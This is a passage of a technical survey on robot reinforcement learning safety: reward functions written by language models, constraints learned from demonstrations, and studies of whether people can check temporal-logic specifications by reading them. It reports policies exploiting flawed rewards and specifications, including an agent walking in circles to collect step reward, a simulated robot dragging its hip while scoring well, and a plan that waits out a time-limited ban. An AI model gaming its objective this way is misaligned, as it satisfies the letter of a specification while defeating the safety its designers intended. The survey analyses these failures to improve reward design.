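The log allows an estimate of the heavier weight's effect. Dividing the recorded penalty by its weight and by the number of steps gives the average change in the robot's commands from one step to the next. This average was about 1.1 before training. By the end of training, it had risen to about 3.0 with the weight of 0.1 and to about 1.8 with the weight of 0.5. The final average was therefore about 40% lower with the heavier weight, though some of that difference may be due to the other change. Even with the heavier weight, the robot moved more jerkily than before training.

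### The robot that fell at the starting line

Ma and colleagues wanted policies that would also work on a physical robot. In simulation, a robot can often score higher by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally, so a search for the highest score tends to discard rewards with safety terms. Ma and colleagues put the safety requirement into the language model's instructions instead of adding safety terms to the finished reward. Somebody would have had to define those terms by hand, and a term that outweighed the others could have made the robot too cautious to do the task.

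Without the safety requirement, the instructions were only to make a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, run forward at 2 metres per second. The safety version added that the policy would run on a real robot and should be steady, with the torso upright and about 0.34 metres high. It also specified that the legs should move smoothly and stay within their joint limits.

The reward written without the safety instruction was a sum:

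exp(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25 × change in commands − 0.25 × rotation speed

With the instruction, the model wrote a product:

speed × height × orientation × joint limits × smoothness

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. A torso 10 centimetres too low multiplies the reward by 0.61. A joint outside its limits multiplies it by 0, so speed cannot make up for the violation at that step.

| Safety instruction | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the physical robot (m/s) |
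|---|---|---|
| No | 1.83 | 0 |
| Yes | 1.70 | 1.21 |

Without the instruction, the simulated robot ran with three feet and a hip dragging on the ground, and the physical robot fell on its face at the starting line. The reward included a smoothness term, but a robot can move smoothly while dragging its hip.

The difference is large, but the model wrote a new reward from new instructions rather than adding a line to an existing one. Several terms changed at once, so the result doesn't show which of them kept the robot on its feet. The instructions also specified the torso's height and posture, so a person had already done much of the safety engineering. Ma and colleagues measured speed and distance, not how often the torso dropped or a joint passed its limit.

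Multiplying the terms doesn't guarantee that a policy follows the safety rules either. A robot that runs perfectly but exceeds a joint limit on half its time steps averages 0.5 per step, while one that stands still safely gets 0.14. The search also chose among candidate rewards by how closely the policy matched the target speed, without measuring safety, so it would have picked a candidate with weaker safety terms if the resulting policy matched that speed better.

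### Sixteen policies with the same reward

The physical robot also has different dynamics from the simulated one. Ma and colleagues handled this with domain randomisation, which means training the policy under many random values of properties such as friction, mass and motor strength. They first varied each property on its own to find the range in which the existing policy still worked. They then gave these ranges to the language model and asked it to choose which properties to randomise and by how much.

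The physical robot averaged 1.66 metres per second across sixteen sets of randomisation ranges, compared with 1.21 without randomisation. The best set reached 1.83. With ranges designed by people, the robot reached 1.35 using the model's reward function, about the same as the 1.32 for a handmade reward function with twelve terms.

When the model chose the ranges without the earlier measurements, 15 of the 16 policies were jerky and dangerous, and many immediately triggered the motors' protective cut-off. All of them had trained on the same reward, which included factors for smoothness and joint limits, so an engineer inspecting it would have found no safety term missing.

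The safety terms were less successful for a robot hand that had to turn a cube. The best policy trained with the model's reward turned the cube nearly three times as far as the policy trained with the human-designed reward, and didn't drop it. But on average, the policies trained with the model's reward dropped the cube after 16.3 seconds of a 20-second trial, while the other policy never dropped it. This may be partly because the model's reward subtracted only 5 for a drop, while the human-designed reward subtracted 10.

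Later work has applied similar ideas to other robots. In *Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance* (2025), a language model repeatedly revised a reward for a group of robots, and the researchers tested it in simulation and on hardware. In *SLAC* (2025), the researchers wrote one safety reward themselves, which penalises large or abrupt actions, collisions and excessive force, and reused it for every task on their real robots.

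### Recovering reward code from demonstrations

In Eureka and DrEureka, people describe the task in words. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) instead recovers the reward code from demonstrations, a form of inverse reinforcement learning that produces readable code.

A language model receives states from expert runs and random runs, and writes Python functions that should give the expert states higher values. The method scores each function on how well it separates the two groups, shows the model the states the function scored wrongly, and keeps the best revisions. It can also train a policy on the best reward function and add that policy's runs to the bad examples, much as the crosswalk experiment did.

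On a set of grid-world tasks, policies trained on the code GRACE recovered succeeded in 92% of runs, compared with 95% for policies trained on the true reward. GAIL, a standard method that learns its reward as a neural network, succeeded in 31%. GRACE needed eight demonstrations per task, while GAIL had 2,000. GRACE did worse on one of the tasks that Sapora and colleagues invented so that the language model could not have seen them before, succeeding in 35% of runs, compared with 79% for the true reward. It also did poorly on a simulated humanoid, probably because the language model could not interpret so many numbers at once.

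Sapora and colleagues don't report adding a safety term to the recovered code, and there is reason to doubt that the code would already contain one. In the grid world, they counted only the last state of each demonstration as a good example. These examples show what a finished task looks like, but not what the expert avoided on the way. The code also scores one state at a time, so it could express the wet robot's rule only if the state recorded whether the robot was wet.

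*ELEMENTAL* (2024) uses a language model to write the quantities that matter as code, and inverse reinforcement learning to find a weight for each one from demonstrations. An engineer could read the weight on "distance to the nearest person", but, as with the lava penalty, careful demonstrations give little evidence of how large that weight should be.

### Collisions before and after one added term

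No published study appears to have measured how often a policy breaks a rule before and after someone adds a safety line to reward code written by a language model. The closest experiment, in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026), used a handwritten reward to train a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars it could not see. The pillars stayed in almost the same place, so the arm could learn to go round them.

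The original reward subtracted 0.2 for each step in which the arm touched a pillar. The added term also penalised coming within 80 millimetres of one:

1.5 × ((80 − clearance) / 80)²

The penalty is 1.15 per step at a clearance of 10 millimetres and 0.24 at 48 millimetres. Hao trained the arm with pillars 30 millimetres in radius and then tested it with thicker ones.

| Pillar radius | Runs with a collision, without the term | With the term |
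|---|---|---|
| 30 mm (as in training) | 6.5% | 0% |
| 40 mm | 66.7% | 0% |
| 55 mm | 90.4% | 5.3% |

Training with the term increased the average distance at which the arm passed the pillars from 9.6 to 47.9 millimetres and made its path about 19% longer. With or without the term, the arm could not detect that the pillars had grown, so only the extra distance helped.

Raising the penalty for touching a pillar fiftyfold, to 10, worked much less well than the added term. At the largest radius, only 18% of runs reached the goal without a collision, compared with 89.4% with the added term. The collision penalty is zero outside the pillar, so it doesn't penalize the arm for passing close by. An engineer comparing the two versions might well have judged the penalty of 10 to be stricter.

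Increasing the weight of the right term can also hurt training. When Hao raised the weight of the proximity term from 1.5 to 3, the policy never learned to reach the goal in three of ten training runs. The collision rates also have a weakness, because the simulated arm could pass straight through a pillar. Collisions therefore hindered it less than they would a real robot.

An engineer can also put the safety code in a separate cost function instead of adding it to the sum. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a language model writes a function that returns 1 for an unsafe observation and 0 for a safe one. The model has instructions to count near-violations as unsafe, which should create a buffer like the one in Hao's experiment. A constrained learning method can then keep this cost under a limit.

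### Finding a faulty term

Language models often write reward terms that look sensible but train bad behaviour. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe one that gave an agent 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps in any direction earned a full point. The agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, but it learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. In a small grid with lava, reward code written in one attempt lowered the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the failures ended in the lava.

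They also built an automatic check that warns when a policy collects a lot of reward but rarely completes the task, and the language model then revises the code. The check needs a short training run, since it uses results rather than the code, and it can raise false alarms. On one task, switching it off raised the success rate from 71% to 100%, though each version had only three training runs. The check would also miss a safety term that is too weak if the policy still completed the task.

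Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between reward functions for a simple test task. In one condition they saw only the reward functions, and in another they also saw a score for how well each function's ranking of possible behaviours agreed with a person's ranking. The score raised their success at picking functions that trained good policies by 41%. The participants did not have to find a faulty safety term, but the result suggests that even specialists miss a lot when they only read the reward function.

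An example from the same paper shows how this can happen. A self-driving car gets a reward of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% chance of a crash is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the car takes the trip despite the seemingly severe crash penalty. Someone who would rather leave the car parked can discover the fault by ranking the two options, without having to find it in the code.

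## Constraints learned on one task and applied to another

In most of the cases so far, somebody had to know the safety rule before adding it. But some rules are so obvious that nobody thinks to write them down. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should never break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. If the robot can learn this rule from demonstrations of some chores, its owner can apply it to other chores.

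### Inferring what an expert avoids

Inverse constraint learning compares what experts did with what would have earned them more reward. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that has to reach a goal quickly and can take a lower bridge or a longer route over an upper one. A lion occupies the lower bridge, but the simulator leaves it out, so an agent trained in the simulator takes the lower bridge. The expert takes the longer route even though it earns less reward, so there must be something wrong with the lower bridge.

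The ICRL algorithm trains a policy on the known reward and compares its behaviour with the expert's. A neural network learns to forbid states and actions that appear in the policy's behaviour but not in the expert's. The policy then trains again under this constraint, and the two steps repeat. An extra term in the training score penalises the network for forbidding more than necessary. Anwar and colleagues report that the learned constraints also work for agents with different bodies or rewards.

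This approach requires knowing what the expert was trying to achieve. That is easy for the two bridges but harder on a real road, where drivers have different destinations and preferred speeds.

### Mixtures of safe drivers

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoRL, which learns constraints without knowing the demonstrators' rewards. It learns from several demonstrators who had different aims but obeyed the same constraints.

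As in constrained reinforcement learning generally, each constraint limits an expected total cost. CoCoRL assumes that the cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as "the car is speeding" and "the car is too close to another". Nobody has to know the weights or the limit. If F₁(π) and F₂(π) are the expected totals of two features under a policy π, the constraint is:

w₁F₁(π) + w₂F₂(π) ≤ limit

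Suppose two policies each keep their expected cost, a weighted sum of their expected features, within a limit. A third policy flips a fair coin before each trip to decide which of them to follow. Its expected features are the averages of theirs, so its expected cost is the average of their costs and is also within the limit, whatever the weights and the limit are. Averaging the two policies' steering commands can be unsafe, because if one passes a tree on the left and the other passes it on the right, the averaged commands steer into the tree.

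These invented drivers show how the method uses this fact:

| Driver | Time spent speeding | Time spent too close |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | 2% |
| B | 4% | 16% |
| C | 2% | 2% |
| Coin flip between A and B | 11% | 9% |

On a chart with one feature on each axis, drivers A, B and C are the corners of a triangle. Any policy inside the triangle has the same expected features as some mixture of the three drivers, so it is safe even on a route that none of them took. With more features and drivers, the triangle becomes a many-sided shape called a convex hull. CoCoRL uses the hull's sides as constraints when it trains a policy for the new task.

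A policy that spends 18% of its time speeding and 16% too close is outside the triangle. It would be safe if the true rule limited each share to 20%, but unsafe if the rule limited their sum to 20%, which all three drivers obey. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no set of policies larger than the triangle is certain to be safe.

The triangle also excludes a driver who never speeds and never gets too close, because CoCoRL does not assume that less of a feature is safer. One side of the triangle amounts to the rule "drive too close at least 2% of the time". An owner could read and delete this rule, or add a stricter limit on speeding, but Lindner and colleagues do not report testing any edits.

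### One penalty for two tasks

Inverse reinforcement learning cannot always do the same job by learning a penalty that all the demonstrators share, because Lindner and colleagues prove that such a penalty need not exist. Suppose a warehouse robot can use two corridors, and neither may carry more than half of its trips. The only acceptable policy is to split the trips evenly.

In one task, both corridors earn the same reward, so splitting trips evenly between them is optimal only if they carry the same penalty. In another task, the left corridor earns 1 more, so its penalty must be 1 higher than the right corridor's, and no single penalty works for both tasks. Even the right penalty for one task only makes the robot indifferent between the corridors, so always going left scores as well as splitting its trips.

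### Three driving tests

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in a simulated four-way intersection. The demonstrations came from software drivers with different destinations and preferences about speed and heading. In the first test, the task and the traffic stayed the same. In the second, the demonstrators only turned left or right, and the new policy had to go straight. In the third, the demonstrators drove among defensive drivers, and the new policy had to drive among aggressive ones who kept smaller distances.

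CoCoRL was compared with a penalty from inverse reinforcement learning and with an idealised form of imitation that picks the demonstrated policy best suited to the new reward.

| Test | CoCoRL | Learned penalty | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same setting | Safe | Often unsafe | Safe, higher reward than CoCoRL |
| Going straight | Safe | Violations much more frequent | Much lower reward than CoCoRL |
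| Aggressive drivers | Safe | Often unsafe | Unsafe |

The learned penalty usually prevented crashes, which the reward also penalized, but not speeding or driving too close to other vehicles. Lindner and colleagues think violations rose on the new task because the penalty was no longer the right size. The wet robot's lava penalty had the same weakness when a charger disappeared. CoCoRL avoids this problem by learning a limit instead of a penalty, since a higher task reward cannot outweigh a limit.

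CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. When the safe set was small, its search sometimes found no acceptable policy, and the car stood still before the intersection by default. Standing still is safe but earns no reward, so the safety record comes partly from runs in which the car did not drive. Every policy the search found within the safe set obeyed the true constraints.

Those constraints were loose, allowing speeding in up to 20% of time steps, driving too close in 20%, leaving the road in 10% and colliding in 5%. A policy could therefore count as safe and still crash. For a rule such as "never touch an obstacle", the demonstrators would have to be free of collisions, and then every mixture of them would be too.

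The second test also depended on which features the researchers chose. They described each drive with nine features but learned constraints on only the four that recorded speeding, closeness, collisions and leaving the road. One of the other five recorded whether the car had reached its goal by going straight. It was zero in every left or right turn, so including it would have made CoCoRL forbid going straight. Lindner and colleagues say that the method also works with all nine features if the demonstrations are numerous and diverse enough, but adding more left and right turns would not have removed this constraint.

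In a simpler test on a 10 by 10 grid, the robot moved at random 20% of the time during the demonstrations but never moved at random afterwards. Imitation became unsafe under the new dynamics, while CoCoRL stayed safe because it trains a new policy and constrains that policy's results.

### Rules from a decision tree

CoCoRL's inequalities are readable with two features, but with more features the hull can have so many sides that they become hard to read. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) aim for rules that people can read in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*. Their tree divides the features into intervals and keeps the ones that contain the experts' data. These intervals form a set of boxes, and anything outside the boxes breaks a rule.

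In their example, a robot travels from the bottom left of a square to the top right, around a forbidden block. The experts' routes fit into two boxes that form an L lying on its side, and the first version of the formula has six clauses. The method then trains a policy under the formula and counts how often it breaks each clause. It deletes clauses that the policy hardly ever breaks, since they forbid nothing attractive. One clause remains:

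x > 0.1 ∧ x < 0.7 ∧ y > 0.3

A robot in this region is breaking the rule. The formula is short and easy to edit, but deleting the other clauses ties it to the current task. A clause that forbids only actions that wouldn't help the robot reach its current goal may matter when the goal moves.

Unlike CoCoRL's safe set, the boxes do not always form a convex set, although Baert and colleagues argue that they do. In their own example, the points (0.1, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.9) are both in the boxes, but the point halfway between them, (0.4, 0.6), is in the forbidden block. CoCoRL's safety proof therefore does not apply to the boxes, though a convex shape would have described this block badly anyway.

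They tested transfer between two simulated robots, a simple "point" robot and a car, and between two tasks, reaching a goal and pushing a box to it. Hazards were present in both tasks. These are the results for the point robot:

| New task | Source of the constraints | Reward | True safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | Same robot, same task | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Reach a goal | Car, same task | 12.2 | 41.0 |
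| Reach a goal | Same robot, pushing | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Push a box | Same robot, same task | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Push a box | Same robot, reaching | 0.6 | 54.5 |

Constraints from the other robot preserved most of the reward but raised the safety cost by almost half. Constraints from the other task did worse. Rules learned from pushing demonstrations were so strict that the robot hardly ever reached its goal, while rules learned from goal-reaching were too loose for pushing and doubled the safety cost. Baert and colleagues conclude that transfer still needs substantial improvement.

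Reading the rules that Baert and colleagues learned from recordings of German motorways can reveal such problems in advance. One rule requires a forward speed of at least 20.67, presumably in metres per second, or about 74 kilometres per hour. It fits the recordings, but in a traffic jam it would conflict with the rule about keeping a distance from the car ahead. Another rule pushes the car towards the left lane when the road is clear, which Baert and colleagues call debatable.

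### One maze, ten goals

Kim and colleagues represent the constraint as a neural network and use demonstrations of several tasks to keep it from becoming too strict. If the demonstrations cover only one task, the network can fit the expert's behaviour by forbidding everything the expert did not do. Experts on other tasks visit more places, and the constraint has to allow those too.

A simulated four-legged robot was trained to reach ten different goals in a maze. It could walk through the walls, but each step inside one had a cost of 1, which was hidden from the learner. The method trains one policy per goal, all under the same constraint, and then revises the constraint to forbid places that these policies visit and the experts avoid.

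The network trained on all ten tasks recovered most of the maze, and the policies matched the experts' rewards and constraint violations. A network trained on one task predicted nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the goals. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs by averaging or taking the maximum also failed.

The maze experiment tested policies only on the same ten goals used to learn the constraint. It shows that varied tasks improve the constraint, but it doesn't measure how often the robot would walk through a wall on the way to a new goal. Kim and colleagues do prove that, with enough tasks drawn at random from some distribution, policies for new tasks from that distribution will be about as safe as the experts on average. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many tasks.

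The method requires a known reward for each task, which CoCoRL does not. Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL only replays mixtures of expert behaviour and so cannot generalise meaningfully. This objection is fair when the features record every state and action, but too strong for the intersection, where the policy had to match the demonstrators only in how often four kinds of event happened.

### Carrying a new object on a tray

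*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) presents TCL, a method that learns the task reward and the constraint together. TCL first infers one overall reward from the demonstrations. It then explains as much of the behaviour as it can with a simple task reward and treats the rest as the constraint.

In one simulated task, a robot moves an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. The researchers allowed the task reward to depend only on the positions of the tray and the goal, so the requirement to keep the object upright ended up in the constraint. The split between reward and constraint therefore relies heavily on a person's choice of features. If the task reward had included tilt, the method might have learned to keep the object upright as part of the task and dropped that requirement when the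 task changed.

TCL learned a constraint from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. Jang and colleagues then trained new policies under this constraint and tested them in 6,000 settings with three types of object. Success required the object to be upright at the goal. With new objects, TCL succeeded in up to 89.1% of runs and beat ICRL, the next-best method, by up to 72%. TCL also had the lowest violation rates in two other tasks, following a wall at a set distance and wiping a surface with a minimum force, each tested on 100 new curved surfaces.

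After demonstrations with a bar, a real robot arm carried a T-shaped object. It also followed a new wall without dropping a ball. Jang and colleagues do not give success rates for these trials. Training each algorithm on the real robot took two hours, and a motorised mechanism put the object back whenever it fell. The constraint transferred, but the robot still had to practise and could break the constraint while practising.

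Like GRACE's reward code, ICRL and TCL have no memory of earlier steps. Cho and colleagues used both as baselines in their tests, where the true rules concerned the order and timing of events.

### Rules that leave no trace

No method can learn a constraint that never changed what the experts did. If the goal had been beside the upper bridge, the expert would have taken that bridge with or without the lion, and the demonstration would contain no evidence about the lion. The obstacle missing from Liu and colleagues' formula is a different case, because the experts had steered around it but the learner did not need the clause.

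Kim and colleagues work out that identifying a constraint completely would take as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Every expert must be optimal and able to get more reward without the constraint. A 10 by 10 grid with five actions would require 500 such experts. Kim and colleagues consider this unrealistic and aim for safe behaviour on likely tasks instead.

Lindner and colleagues show what can be learned if the demonstrators are optimal and their rewards depend only on the features. In the example with three drivers, suppose some policy speeds 27.4% of the time and gets too close 0.6% of the time. Under any reward that makes driver A's behaviour better than B's and C's, this policy would be better still. Driver A did not choose it, so it must be forbidden. The demonstrations do not show whether the policy that speeds 18% of the time and gets too close 16% of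 the time is also forbidden.

The same argument would also imply that perfectly careful driving is forbidden, because driver C would have preferred it to 2% and 2%. C more likely made a few mistakes. CoCoRL's safety guarantee does not rely on this argument and requires only that the demonstrators stayed within the limits.

### Constraints that depend on the brakes

A learned constraint can also be specific to the vehicle it was learned from. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that inverse constraint learning approximates the set of states from which a failure, such as hitting a wall, is unavoidable, rather than the smaller set of failures itself. The larger set depends on the vehicle's dynamics.

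For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second on a dry road needs 10 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second squared. An expert driver can safely wait until the car is 10 metres from a wall before braking. On ice, where the brakes slow it by only 1 metre per second squared, the car needs 50 metres. A constraint learned on the dry road would still allow the car to be 11 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, when a crash on ice is already certain.

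The paper suggests collecting demonstrations under several dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all of the constraints forbid. The result should be closer to the wall itself, and a planner could then work out the stopping distance for the new car. The paper also points out that transfer is easier with features that do not depend on the dynamics. CoCoRL used such features at the intersection, where "collision" meant the same thing for defensive and aggressive drivers.

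Learned rewards can also fail to transfer. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies this problem when the constraints are known and the reward is not. A reward that includes a penalty for unsafe behaviour may reproduce the expert's behaviour perfectly and still fail under new dynamics or constraints. To guarantee transfer to any dynamics or constraints, the learner has to recover the true reward up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes choosing which dynamics the expert should demonstrate next, which reduces the number of demonstrations needed.

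Other recent work focuses on learning and enforcing constraints. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) builds on the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues to train the kind of barrier that safety filters use. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) applies a learned collision constraint to a quadcopter and a swimming robot.

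### Safety without an explicit constraint

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, a method that uses the known task reward and does not try to recover a constraint. It trains a network to estimate the probability p that a state comes from the demonstrations. The agent receives the task reward multiplied by p, plus (1 − p) ln p, which is a penalty of about 0.01 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. SafeQIL also limits the estimated value of an unfamiliar state, using a demonstrated state as the reference.

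For each of four simulated tasks, the researchers recorded 40 demonstrations by a person using a keyboard. The person's safety cost was zero in every task.

| Task | Cost, no constraint | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 49.2 | 34.2 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle within a boundary | 392.2 | 29.3 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
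| Push a box | 245.4 | 57.2 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost in every task but did not come close to the person's results, and it achieved almost nothing useful in the last two tasks. Methods with explicit constraints were not reliably better. On the first task, ICRL with its original settings had a cost of 62.6, compared with 61.0 for the same learning algorithm without a constraint. A later variant, VICRL, had the lowest cost of any trained policy on the boundary task, at 5.5.

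Papadopoulos and Vouros trained and tested each policy on the same task, so their results do not measure transfer. SafeQIL also produces no separate rule that an owner could edit or move to another task. Its network could be reused, but a new task may lead the robot through safe places the person never visited, and the network would penalise those too.

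## Whether people can check a specification by reading it

A readable objective makes a robot safer only if somebody reads it and notices what it permits. Araki and colleagues found the learned green-light rule by inspection, but they had the true automaton to compare it with. An owner usually has only the learned specification and an idea of what the robot should do.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested how well people can check a specification by reading it. They first searched for research from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, and found 25 papers that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three of the papers cited social science in support, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

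### Judging plans in capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. The participants judged specifications for a grid version of capture the flag. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved.

Each participant saw 30 of 60 cases. Each case had a starting map and a specification in signal temporal logic that limited where blue could go and when. Participants had to judge whether every plan that satisfies the specification wins, some plan that satisfies it loses, or no plan can satisfy it. The specification appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants practised beforehand with feedback, and each correct answer earned them 67 cents.

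On average they got 13.6 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%. But half the specifications were valid, so someone who approved all of them without reading them would have scored about 50%.

Participants usually recognized valid specifications, but they also usually accepted invalid ones that allowed blue to lose, which is the more dangerous error. Siu and colleagues suggest that they looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

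### The robot that waits

An invented example shows why one winning plan is not enough. In a simpler game on a 10 by 10 grid, a robot has 30 steps to reach a goal and must never come within one square of a red player. At each step it moves one square north, south, east or west, or stays put. It starts at (1, 2), the goal is at (9, 2), and a red player stands between them at (5, 2). The specification is:

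F[0,30] (x = 9 ∧ y = 2) ∧ G[0,15] ¬(4 ≤ x ≤ 6 ∧ 1 ≤ y ≤ 3)

The first clause requires the robot to reach the goal by time 30. The second keeps it out of the nine squares on and around the red player. The obvious route, two squares north, eight east and two south, wins in 12 steps, so the specification looks safe.

The robot can also wait at the start for 13 steps and then walk straight east. At time 15, when the ban ends, it is at (3, 2) and has obeyed the ban throughout. At time 16 it reaches (4, 2), next to the red player, and loses. Its plan still satisfies the formula, because the same path gets to the goal at time 21. Changing the 15 to 30 would fix the specification.

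A reader who imagines a sensible robot will not think of this plan. With five options at each step, there are about 10²¹ possible sequences of 30 moves, too many for anyone to check one by one.

### Experience, format and confidence

Participants who knew more about formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and scores varied a lot among those familiar with the methods. Format made no significant difference to scores, although participants preferred the English text. Unfamiliar symbols were therefore probably not the main obstacle.

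Complexity had no significant effect either. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols, and errors tended to increase slightly with complexity. All were short compared with what most mobile robots would need, so the result is weak evidence about long specifications.

People's confidence was almost useless as a guide to whether they were right. They were more confident when they were right, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Those familiar with formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong, so an owner would learn little by asking a specialist if they are sure.

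The task was new to all the participants, and Siu and colleagues decline to use it to predict how well people would check a real robot. An owner who knows the robot and has to deal with its mistakes might check more carefully.

### Common misreadings

Some errors come from misunderstanding the logic itself. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied these errors in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of the team attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic, and nobody else in the audience spotted it, though some of them knew the logic.

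They surveyed students who had taken lectures on the logic and researchers who had some experience with it. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. These are the shares of wrong answers:

| Participants | Reading a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

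Greenman and colleagues took most of the questions from an earlier survey, picking the ones that had revealed the most misconceptions. So the rates are probably higher than they would be for typical formulas of the same length.

The most common writing error was leaving out "always". For example, the rule "pedestrian → X brake", where X means "in the next step", requires the robot to brake at the second step if there is a pedestrian at the first, but it does not apply to pedestrians who appear later. The correct rule is "G(pedestrian → X brake)", where G means "always".

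People misread "until" in two ways. Half of the 2021 students, and nine of the eleven in 2022, missed that "x until y" requires y to happen eventually. Other participants thought x had to stop once y happened. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second mistake with a robot whose motor is on until it reaches its destination. A person would expect the motor to switch off on arrival, but the formula "motor U destination" allows it to keep running.

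"Eventually" caught several researchers. Suppose a robot may cross a road exactly once, and somebody writes:

F (crossing ∧ X G ¬crossing)

The formula means that at some point the robot is crossing and from the next step on it never crosses again. A robot that crosses ten times and then stops for good satisfies it, because "some point" can be the last crossing. Four of the researchers' answers contained this kind of error, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper. Similar mistakes appear in the work on learned policies, such as the misplaced bracket in the rule for the robot that pours rubber ducks.

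In another part of the surveys, participants judged whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula. They did better at this than Siu and colleagues' participants did at capture the flag. This is unsurprising, since they had only one sequence to judge and two possible answers. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data, they again found that people had more difficulty recognising sequences that broke the formula.

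Teaching may help. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor that generates wrong answers from known misconceptions. When a learner picks one, the tutor shows an example of why it is wrong, and the learner can step through a sequence to see which parts of a formula hold at each moment. About 250 users answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong, most often by assuming an "always" that was not there. This confirms that the misconceptions are common, but an overall error rate cannot show whether the tutor reduces them.

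### Drawing example paths

The obvious remedy for reading too passively is to make people work through examples. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), a follow-up to the capture-the-flag study. They list the crosswalk paper by Liu and colleagues among those that claim their results are interpretable but give no evidence from people.

The study used the simpler game, in which the robot has 30 steps to reach a goal. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as safe or unsafe, so guessing would score 50%. A control group only had to answer. Two other groups also had to draw paths that satisfied the specification. They had to draw three winning paths before approving a specification, or one losing path before rejecting it. For one of these groups, software checked each path and refused any that broke the specification.

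| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. With about 15 people per group after exclusions, the experiment could easily have missed a ten-percentage-point improvement, but its results give little reason to expect a large one. Overall accuracy was 65%, which Hurley and colleagues consider unacceptable for most real uses.

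Many participants struggled to draw paths that satisfied the specification, and in the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke it. But people who drew correct paths sometimes still approved unsafe specifications. When the specification was unsafe, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with paths that satisfied it. For example, someone judging the robot that waits could draw three different correct routes around the red player and still approve the specification.

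One participant had a better strategy, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. A person could use this strategy to find the plan that waits for the ban to expire. Hurley and colleagues suggest that training people to look for such cases, or having software find them, may work better than asking for examples in general.

Unlike Siu and colleagues, they found no significant difference in accuracy between safe and unsafe specifications. The tendency to approve may therefore depend on how the question is asked.

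### Judging examples instead of formulas

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool that chooses examples for people to check. The user describes a rule in English, and a language model writes several candidate versions of it in a formal language. PICK then finds examples on which the candidates disagree and asks the user to accept or reject each example. It drops a candidate after two of the user's answers count against it.

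Their most detailed comparison uses regular expressions, which are patterns that define acceptable strings of text. One group of 50 people read four candidates and chose one, or said that none was correct. Another group of 50 judged examples without seeing the candidates. These are the shares who reached the right answer:

| Pattern | Reading candidates | Judging examples |
|---|---|---|
| Words of a's and b's with b in every even position | 22% | 72% |
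| Times on a 24-hour clock | 62% | 84% |
| Valid calendar dates | 26% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% |

The first three differences are significant. The dates are the most relevant to safety because none of the four candidates was correct. Only about a quarter of the readers rejected all four, compared with two thirds of those who judged examples.

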